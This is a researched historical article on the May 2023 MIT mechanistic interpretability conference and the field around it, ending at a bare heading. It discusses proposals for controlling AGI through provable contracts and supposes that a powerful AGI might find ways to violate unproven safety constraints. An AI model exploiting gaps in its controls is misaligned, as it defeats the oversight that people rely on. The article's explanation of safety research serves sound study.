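# The MIT Mechanistic Interpretability Conference of May 2023

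## Mechanistic interpretability and its researchers before May 2023

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (MI), a field of artificial intelligence, study the internal parts of a trained neural network to try to reverse-engineer the algorithms it has learned. Some of them met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 6 and 7 May 2023 for a conference on the subject. The term "mechanistic interpretability" was then about three years old, and the people who used it formed a small group, largely separate from the academics who had studied the internal workings of language models since about 2016.

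Training produces the rules that a neural network follows by adjusting its weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs are good enough. For each input, the network then computes a second set of numbers, its activations. Researchers can read all these numbers and still not know what the network is doing. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program. Ten months later, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used a similar comparison in the first explicit definition of MI. They described researchers recovering the computations of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a small group of connected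 parts that carries out one identifiable behavior.

### How a language model continues "ABABA"

*Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's (2024) history of the term, uses a standard example in which a language model receives the text "ABABA" and predicts "B". Suppose each letter is one token, the unit of text that the model handles. The model keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text. At first the list encodes only the token at that position, and each layer of the network then adds to these numbers. Information moves between positions through components called attention heads. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each earlier one, and copies information mostly from the positions where the two match best.

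Two heads in different layers are enough for the prediction, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The "B" in second place now carries the mark "came after A", and so does the "B" in fourth place.
2. At the fifth position the current token is "A". A head in a later layer, the induction head, has a query there that matches keys with the mark "came after A", so it attends to positions two and four.
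3. The same head copies the token at those positions, "B", and so raises the model's score for "B" as the next token.

An induction head can only use information that another head has already written, which is why Elhage and colleagues found such heads in models with two attention layers and never in models with one. A one-layer model uses something closer to a lookup table of which tokens tend to follow which. The two-layer rule works for any "A" and "B". The researchers tested this by giving a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

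Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the ability of language models to predict later words in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to draw on. They argued that some of these heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. They had causal evidence for small models but, as they acknowledged, mainly correlations for large ones.

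Later experiments support the causal claim in somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers silenced all the induction heads in three language models and tested the models on artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Silencing an equal number of other heads made little difference. Researchers are still studying how induction heads form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

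### Where the name came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set the work apart from other interpretability research. Around 2018, that research mostly focused on image classifiers, and its dominant tool was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a classifier's answer. Many machine learning researchers had come to distrust these maps. Olah later recalled, in a post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, that a senior colleague at Google Brain had told him all interpretability was "bullshit". He wanted a label that would persuade such people to reconsider.

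The work became public as the Circuits thread, a series of articles that researchers at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. The online journal Distill carried the thread and ran it through an open Slack channel. It described the thread as early-stage exploratory research on InceptionV1, an image model with around 10,000 neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series with three claims that it labeled speculative: networks contain understandable features, weights connect these features into circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Its best example was a family of neurons that detect curves. The researchers worked out the detection algorithm from the weights, then set new weights by hand to implement it, and the resulting neurons imitated the originals fairly closely. They also reported that some neurons respond to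 several unrelated things, an obstacle that has occupied the field ever since. One neuron in InceptionV1 fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Some of these researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic and switched from studying image models to language models. Their new series, the Transformer Circuits thread, included both of the early papers on induction heads. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" appeared often in the series, and others adopted it.

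### Two communities

The circuits approach was new in computer vision but had close precedents in natural language processing. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of the later friction to newcomers entering that field without engaging the researchers already working in it.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar and other linguistic structure since about 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The NLP researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. They also studied attention heads and single neurons, sometimes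 altering them to see how the output changed. They had already argued at length over whether a probe's success is evidence of what information the model itself uses.

Many members of the MI community came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many had joined because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human existence and that understanding how it works would lower the risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack servers, or at invite-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the MIT conference as their example of such a workshop. Some MI researchers argued against publishing because they thought the findings might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP academics had never heard of the forums, so an MI researcher who saw none of them there could easily conclude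 that they weren't interested.

When MI researchers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that MI papers presented known results as discoveries. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Much of this evidence is social media posts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the older community's venues, so their history gives one side. But at least one case, activation patching, is easy to check. In this technique, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them matter. Neel Nanda's popular guide to MI credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

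With two communities doing similar work under different names, the word "mechanistic" came to have four meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate them as follows:

- In the narrow technical sense, MI is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate representations. Tests that only compare inputs with outputs fall outside it, and so do studies that only find correlations.
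- In the broad technical sense it is any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not.
- In the narrow cultural sense it is whatever the MI community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense it is all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

The induction-head account of "ABABA" counts as MI in all four senses. It fails a still stricter test that some researchers have proposed, which requires explaining the complete causal path from input to output. That explanation would also have to cover how the model detects the repeating pattern in "ABABA" and what happens between the head's attention to the earlier "B" and the final prediction. The cultural senses have less to do with method. Andreas suspected in 2024 that the label was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

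Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the MI community but also credit it with the field's new popularity, and they warn against taking its energy and the opportunities it created for granted. Those opportunities included millions of dollars in MI grants from charities concerned with AI risk. By 2024, many NLP researchers had adopted the MI label for their own work.

### Max Tegmark's group in spring 2023

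Saphra and Wiegreffe's list of funders includes the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a physicist at MIT. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tegmark signed the letter and publicly defended it. His research group had come to interpretability from physics. It had built software that searches data for the formula behind them, and had studied "grokking", in which a network that has only memorized its training examples abruptly begins to generalize. Two papers from that spring show what the group hoped to find inside networks.

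The first, posted in March 2023 and later revised, is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. As developers make language models larger, the average prediction error (the loss) falls smoothly, following a power law, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. To explain this, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. In their model, a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

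The smooth curve then follows from how often each quantum is useful. Suppose that the k-th most useful quantum helps on a share of the data proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has extra loss on the data where the others would help, and the total share of that data shrinks roughly as 1/n^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, and the avoidable part of the loss falls as 1/N^α. It falls more slowly with the amount of training data D, as 1/D^(α/(α+1)), because it takes a lot of data to include enough examples of rare quanta.

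Michaud and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. Networks mastered each subtask abruptly, while their average performance improved smoothly, as the model predicts. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, where performance on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. This would fit the hypothesis if most predictions draw on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues conceded that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by the similarity of their gradients, which indicate how each weight affects the loss on a given prediction. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of about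 1.08, and they measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory but supports it only weakly, because any α from 0.04 to 0.44 would also fit.

The hypothesis appealed to interpretability researchers because, if it were right, understanding a network would mean listing its quanta. Later theorists have kept the idea but changed the details. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes alternatives after finding that the original model usually underestimates one of the scaling exponents.

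The second paper, *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), came out in May 2023. It trains a network to be easier to read instead of decoding a finished one. Its method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), assigns each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the loss for every connection, equal to the connection's strength times its length, much as a long nerve fiber takes up energy and room in a brain. It also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer if that shortens the wiring. Most connections shrink to almost nothing, and the rest tend to form separate modules visible in a diagram.

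One test was addition modulo 59, in which totals wrap around at 59 like hours on a clock. The trained network had three visible modules and answered every problem correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed any one module, accuracy fell to between 15% and 34%. They compared the arrangement to majority voting, though a three-member majority vote would normally survive the loss of one member. On handwritten digits, BIMT reached 98.0% accuracy, against 98.5% for ordinary training. On two of the three formula-fitting tasks, the error rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, from a very low base. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop-class processor within two hours, and Liu and colleagues left open whether the method would work on large language models. At least one later project, *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*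 (2024), combined BIMT with software that searches for circuits automatically.

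## The conference of 6 and 7 May 2023

The conference ran from 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 May to 6 p.m. on Sunday 7 May 2023. Its speakers included the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and its organizers planned a poster display and a dinner cruise for participants. No program or list of participants seems to be public, and no known document names the organizers or the funders. The surviving evidence is a registration form, a web page by Omohundro, and a few brief mentions by Saphra and Wiegreffe.

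### Name and date

The form, MIT's *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*, describes the event as "the May 6-7 MIT AI conference on mechanistic interpretability". The name "Artificial Neuroscience", which compares the study of trained networks to the study of brains, does not seem to have caught on. Omohundro (2023) called the event the "MIT Mechanistic Interpretability Conference" in *Provably Safe AGI*. Saphra and Wiegreffe use nearly the same name in their reference list, though they count it among "workshops" in their text. These sources almost certainly refer to the same meeting, because Omohundro dates his talk to 7 May, the second day on the form, and there is no sign of another MIT conference on the subject that year.

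The form gives no year, but it mentions "Saturday May 6". May 6 fell on a Saturday in 2017 and 2023 and will next do so in 2028. The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from 2020, so only 2023 fits.

A timeline in Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides from November 2024 appears to conflict with this date, since it places "MIT MI workshop" near the label "July 2023". The label probably belongs to something else, because it is already on the previous slide, before the workshop appears, along with an entry for MI research and discussion on online forums. It may mark the end of the period when the community shared most of its work that way, which their paper puts at mid-2023. The entry after the workshop doesn't fit July either. It records the first self-described MI paper at an academic conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which met in May 2023, when Eric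 Michaud of Tegmark's group spoke there. Omohundro dated his own talk on a page he posted the same month, and the form matches his date.

### Posters, travel and a harbor cruise

On the form, the organizers asked for each person's role and affiliation ("university, company or organization"), so they expected people from industry as well as academics. They also invited offers to contribute "beyond simply learning and having fun conversations". Participants could propose a poster, and the organizers would print accepted ones free of charge.

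Participants could also request a hotel room by giving their check-in and check-out dates, or ask for travel reimbursement by sending an itinerary and an estimated cost. In the form, the organizers didn't promise to grant every request or specify who would pay for the rooms. The Saturday evening cruise on Boston Harbor was still tentative when they wrote the form. They offered to cover each participant's place on the cruise and asked people to inquire about bringing guests. The form lists no registration fee.

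These offers suggest that the organizers had money to spend and expected some people to come from outside Boston. The size of the event is hard to infer because the form doesn't list an attendance limit or a room.

The posters would have been useful to MI researchers, who had few places to present their work in person. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first MI workshop at a major machine learning conference to 2024.

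### Was it invite-only?

People who wanted to register were asked to fill out the form, which doesn't mention invitations or selecting participants. Only posters needed to be accepted. The form therefore doesn't read like the registration for one of Saphra and Wiegreffe's "invite-only workshops".

Both descriptions could be accurate. The organizers may have emailed the link to people they had chosen, in which case the form didn't need to mention an invitation. They could also have used the questions about affiliation and role to screen applicants, although organizers of open conferences ask the same questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe, writing more than a year later, don't explain why they call the meeting invite-only. Without an invitation email or an announcement, it is hard to tell who could register.

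The answer affects how well the conference supports their account of the two communities. If the organizers chose the participants, the meeting is a clear example of MI researchers working in a closed group. If anyone could register, the main obstacle for an outside academic would have been finding out about it, as with the online forums.

### Speakers

Omohundro is the only person named as attending the conference in any known public source. On the Sunday, he argued that mathematical proof could keep people safe as developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He also posted a short video and his slides. Since he spoke about guaranteeing AI safety, the organizers evidently did not limit the program to reverse-engineering networks.

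He was not the only speaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that speakers at MI meetings often include longstanding NLP interpretability researchers. They cite three meetings, including the MIT conference, but name no speakers. When they classify paper authors, they count anyone with close ties to the ACL's interpretability community as an NLP interpretability researcher. That group is far too large to show who spoke at MIT.

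Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore use the same conference to illustrate both the MI community's separateness and its growing contact with the older field. Both can be true, because the organizers of a closed meeting can still invite outsiders. If they are right about the speakers, some NLP researchers were already in touch with the MI community in May 2023, when others were still learning that it existed.

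Contact in the other direction was more limited. Later in 2023, the organizers of the BlackboxNLP workshop invited MI researchers to a panel on "mechanistic interpretability", where the participants discussed the divide. Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, conceded there that his community had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at specialized NLP venues. A year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported in their slides that MI researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach.

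The available CVs don't support adding likely names to the list of speakers. David Bau of Northeastern University, who studies the internals of image and language models, is an obvious candidate because he completed his doctorate at MIT and later helped to organize workshops with Tegmark. His CV lists many invited talks, including three at AI safety or interpretability events run by MIT and Harvard groups between January and March 2023, but none for April or May of that year. Bau may have attended without giving a talk, or left one off the list, but no source shows that he was at the conference.

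Michaud, then Tegmark's doctoral student and the lead author of the paper on quanta, doesn't mention the conference on his website either. For May 2023 he lists only a talk on grokking at ICLR in Kigali, Rwanda. This is weaker evidence than Bau's CV, because Michaud lists just three "selected talks" and might have left out a local conference.

### Host and funders

It is plausible that Max Tegmark's group hosted the conference, but the evidence is circumstantial. Neither the form nor Omohundro's page names a host, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the event only to "MIT".

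The Tegmark AI Safety Group's interests fit the conference. On its home page, the group calls MI its main focus and gives three motivations, in increasing order of ambition: to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it. To guarantee it, the group hopes to extract the knowledge and algorithms that a network has learned and rebuild them in a form that allows formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets a stated specification. Omohundro's talk about proof would have suited a program that this group put together. The group also had some experience of organizing such events by the following year, when NEMI's *Call for Submissions* (2024), for the first New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, listed Tegmark as one of two senior organizers and Michaud as one of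 four student organizers.

However, the home page doesn't mention the conference, and Tegmark's group was not the only one at MIT interested in interpretability. Bau had spent six years there in Antonio Torralba's laboratory, where he and Torralba published on what individual units in image networks respond to. Jacob Andreas, also at MIT, worked with them on automatic descriptions of neurons. Bau's CV lists a talk in January 2023 at an MIT seminar on machine learning interpretability. The conference's subject and its connection to MIT are therefore not enough to identify the host.

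Even less is known about the funding. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, is an obvious guess because it funds MI research, but no known source connects it to the conference. MIT, another charity or a company could equally have paid.

### The July meeting on language models and physics

Tegmark and Michaud spoke at another MIT event that year, which is easy to confuse with the conference because it took place in the month shown on Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides. The program for MIT's *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023) gives the date as Friday 21 July 2023. Kevin Burdge, Joshua Borrow and Mark Vogelsberger organized the one-day event in the physics department, and most of the afternoon was about using language models in research and teaching. Registration was free and open to everyone at MIT, and people could also join by Zoom,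 so the event is a poor match for the invite-only MI workshop that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

Its records are far more complete than those of the May conference. MIT's online program lists the title, speaker and length of every talk, and the names of more than 150 participants. The morning session was about the computer science behind language models. It opened with a remote keynote by Yann LeCun of New York University and Meta, followed by Andreas's talk, "Language Models as World Models?". Michaud and Tegmark spoke later in the session, one after the other, for 15 minutes each.

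In talks elsewhere, Michaud presented the quantization model and Tegmark spoke on "Keeping AI under control through mechanistic interpretability". They may have discussed similar material at the May conference, but no source records either of them speaking there.

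## Steve Omohundro's talk on provably safe AI

The only talk from the conference whose content is public is the one by Omohundro. In his own summary, the argument for provably safe AGI runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI may arrive soon. The forecasting site Metaculus then estimated 2026 for "weak" AGI and 2031 for AGI with robots, with superintelligence about six months after AGI. Omohundro added that half of AI researchers saw more than a 10% chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AGI.
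2. Current alignment methods, which adjust a model's behavior to suit human preferences, are important but too "soft" to guarantee safety. Omohundro wanted guardrails that would hold even against an adversary.
3. Mathematical proof can provide them.
4. Theorem provers, programs that search for formal proofs or check them, are improving quickly. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search could prove 82.6% of a set of theorems that its developers had held out of its training. The theorems came from Metamath, a library of computer-checked mathematics.
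5. People should therefore use these tools to build a network of proven contracts, which would limit what an AI could do in the world.

The conclusion also holds only if people can state in a formal language what an AI may and may not do. This premise isn't in the summary, and most of the later dispute has been about it.

### Why checking a proof is easy

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker only has to confirm each step, but finding the proof is much harder. If a prover had just two options at each step, there would be about 10^30 candidate proofs of 100 steps. Splitting the problem into two separate searches for 50-step proofs would reduce the total to about 2 × 10^15.

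The proof checker can be very simple. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the paper that grew out of the talk, cites one for Metamath that is 300 lines of Python. People don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, and need to understand only the checker and the specification, which formally states what a program must do.

Binary addition makes a small example. The specification is that, given two ten-digit binary numbers s and t, the program must return the last ten binary digits of s + t. The program works from right to left, as people do on paper, and starts with a carry of 0. At each position it counts the ones among three digits: one from s, one from t, and the carry. It then follows this table:

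| Ones among the three digits | Digit written | New carry | Digit + 2 × new carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The proof depends on the first and last columns of the table always agreeing. Let W be the number written after i positions, c the current carry, and S and T the numbers formed by the last i digits of s and t. The proof shows that W + 2^i × c = S + T at every stage. Both sides start at 0. At the next position, the right side grows by 2^i times the sum of the two new digits, and the left side grows by the same amount because the table preserves the total of the three digits. After ten positions, W equals s + t, except for a possible final carry worth 1,024, which the specification ignores.

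This short argument covers all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers without testing any of them, and it works equally well for 64-digit numbers, which have too many pairs to test. But it guarantees only what the specification requires. The program returns 76 for 1,000 + 100, because 1,100 doesn't fit into ten binary digits. The proof is still valid, because the specification doesn't require the program to return 1,100.

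### The paper of September 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro name Omohundro's talk at the conference as one of three origins of the approach in their paper, along with a 2018 talk by Tegmark and a 2013 paper by Omohundro. They also include a photograph of the conference, which they call the largest in the field to date, to show how few people worked on mechanistic interpretability. They say speakers there reported breakthroughs in understanding how language models represent knowledge and algorithms, but they don't name the speakers. They cite a page on Tegmark's website for the event, which makes it more likely that his group hosted it, although the paper doesn't identify a host.

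The paper defines the talk's "contracts" more exactly. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. Computer chips would likewise run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. George Necula proposed this type of software in the 1990s. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

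Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find it. The argument is mathematically sound, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find. The argument also applies only to a mathematical description of the computer and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

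Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks for learning and then replacing them with ordinary code, because they consider the networks' inner workings too messy to verify. Networks learn well because a developer can calculate which way to adjust each weight. That advantage no longer matters once training ends, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary code to run the same algorithm just as efficiently.

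Someone still has to get the algorithm out of the network. The AI could write down what it knows, as a scientist does, but Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only an AGI could do this well, by which time it might be too late. Their alternative is for a second AI with full access to the first one's network to extract the algorithm and rewrite it as code. They call this "artificial neuroscience", a name the organizers also used on the registration form, and equate it with MI. Humans would keep control of the specification. AI would help them make it complete and would find the proof.

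### A test on small networks

Tegmark's group soon tried out the extraction step. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) presented MIPS, a system they built to turn small trained networks into Python programs. They chose 62 tasks on lists of numbers, such as adding binary numbers, finding the largest number so far, and simulating an object on a spring. For each task, they looked for the smallest recurrent neural network that could do it perfectly. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and uses a set of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory.

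MIPS simplifies the network's weights without changing what the network computes, then examines the hidden states. In the network for binary addition, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. In other networks, the hidden states lay on a regular grid, which MIPS could convert to whole numbers. MIPS then tabulates how each state leads to the next and searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table. For binary addition, it rediscovered the carrying method in the example above.

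MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when Michaud and colleagues gave it examples and three attempts per task. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. MIPS's 30 failures matter more for the 2023 plan than the comparison with GPT-4. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so each of those 30 networks had learned an algorithm that MIPS failed to recover. In some cases noise put wrong entries in the table. In others the network stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS couldn't handle.

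These networks were also tiny. Sixteen tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. Michaud and colleagues called the work "a modest first attempt" and suggested extending it to transformers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites their paper, applies program synthesis to attention.

Michaud and colleagues verified only the binary adder. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and wrote the specification and intermediate claims themselves. Dafny then confirmed that the program was correct for every pair of ten-digit numbers. This completed the whole plan for one algorithm, from trained network to verified code. Addition already has a known specification, but developers often use neural networks for tasks such as recognizing a face because nobody can specify them exactly.

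### Can anyone specify harm?

In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group that broadened the proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI against both.

Andrew Dickson's main objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that certain software bugs would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

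Proving that something won't harm humans is harder still. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of what they could do. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesizer were valid, the owner would still have to know that the actual machine matched the one in the proof, down to the wiring.

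Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model is accurate. He says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". People who share Omohundro's fear of superintelligence have doubts too. On the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the answer to *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* is no, because any proof about real-world behavior could rest on a mistake about the world.

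Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, it might establish only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If sensors later show the real system departing from the model, a simpler and safer controller can take over.

For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. This would be far easier than simulating a body, though it would block some useful gene therapies. A commenter on Dickson's essay similarly says that the proposals include narrow guarantees, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

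These replies answer Dickson's claim that a useful guarantee needs a complete simulation, but a guarantee would still need evidence that the model is cautious in the right places. For example, Ammann's test would miss one of Dickson's examples, in which someone inserts harmful DNA directly into a cell. Ammann answers the question of whether the machine matches the proof by saying that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, but she accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware.

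She concedes that the approach does not seem promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and critical software. Tegmark and Omohundro had likewise written that proof could help with cybersecurity before anyone knew how to specify "Don't harm humans". Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds also support verified software, so there is broad agreement on that part of the program, though it is much narrower than the claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI.

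Hatfield-Dodds also objects to replacing networks with code because he doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what it does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that nothing would be lost. The MIPS experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it used only tasks with short, exact solutions.

### Proofs by AI in 2025 and 2026

Tegmark has since adopted the term "vericoding" for having AI write software together with a proof that it meets a human's specification. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he reported vericoding success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He said that success on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% figure appears to combine several models. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best single model verified 89.2% of 782 programs, and 96.8% were verified by at least one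 model.

AI systems have since produced far larger proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A team of Claude agents produced the proof in 11 days. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform the agents used.

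According to Anthropic's technical report, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic adds in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that a separate program confirmed that this line matched the statement in Lean's main library. The work closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof. A mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem told The Next Web (2026) that the result shows a great deal about what formalization can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

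That same month, OpenAI's agents proved a new result, that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Lean has checked this proof too. Checkers can also have faults, and the security company Trail of Bits (2026) found a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a false result pass.

These results strongly support the fourth step of Omohundro's argument, that theorem provers are improving fast. In 2023 he and Tegmark were still answering the objection that full automation would take decades. The proofs also lend some support to the first step, since they are further signs of rapid progress in AI. They don't support the unstated premise about specification. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line of Lean, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but nobody has a comparably short, agreed formal definition of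 "harm". The proofs also don't show that anyone can extract the algorithms of a large network.

Tegmark returned to extraction in a talk on 1 September 2026. In the abstract of *Neural network interpretability*, he describes the "ultimate interpretability challenge" as getting AI systems to export what they have learned into formally verified code themselves. This is closer to the option he and Omohundro worried about in 2023 than to their plan for a second AI to examine the first. In his 2025 talk, he conjectured that networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as they become more intelligent. If so, extraction would work best on the most capable systems, and developers would have to build those systems before they could replace them with verified code.

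## The workshops that followed, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Max Tegmark helped organize two workshops on mechanistic interpretability, one in Vienna in July and one in Boston in August. Both became series, and each held its third edition in the summer of 2026. MI researchers, who had few places to meet in person in 2023, now had two regular workshops. It is unclear whether either series grew out of the MIT conference.

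### The workshops at ICML and NeurIPS

The Vienna workshop took place on 27 July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic conferences. Its organizers announced it as the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. That is fair if the term means work by the MI community, but if it means any research on a model's internals, the first BlackboxNLP workshop was held almost six years earlier.

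*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Barez, Chan and colleagues), the official listing, includes Tegmark and Neel Nanda among the organizers. On the workshop's website (ICML, 2024), the organizers wrote that much of the research was still happening in "relatively disparate circles". They wanted to bring together the separate threads of work in industry and academia, which used slightly different notation and terms. David Bau and Asma Ghandeharioun gave talks, and Chris Olah, who coined the field's name, spoke remotely.

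Researchers submitted more than 140 papers, according to the next edition's website, NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025). The organizers accepted 93, or at most two-thirds. In their call for papers, they had asked for negative results as well as discoveries, and for cases where MI beats simpler methods, such as linear probes, in a fair comparison. Some prizes went to papers that questioned the field's assumptions. Third prize went to a test of the hypothesis that circuits explain model behavior, and Aaron Mueller received an honorable mention for a paper on the difficulties of using counterfactuals to interpret networks.

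The second edition was held on 7 December 2025 at NeurIPS in San Diego, another of the main machine learning conferences. The call for papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) invited any work that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. This is close to the broad technical sense of "mechanistic", which does not require finding causes. More than 600 people attended, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

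That edition was at ICML 2026 in Seoul. In April the organizers gave the date as 10 or 11 July (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the program around a growing debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Broadly, pragmatic researchers look for partial understanding that is useful now, while ambitious ones still hope to reverse-engineer whole networks. No attendance figure for Seoul seems to be public.

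### NEMI 2024

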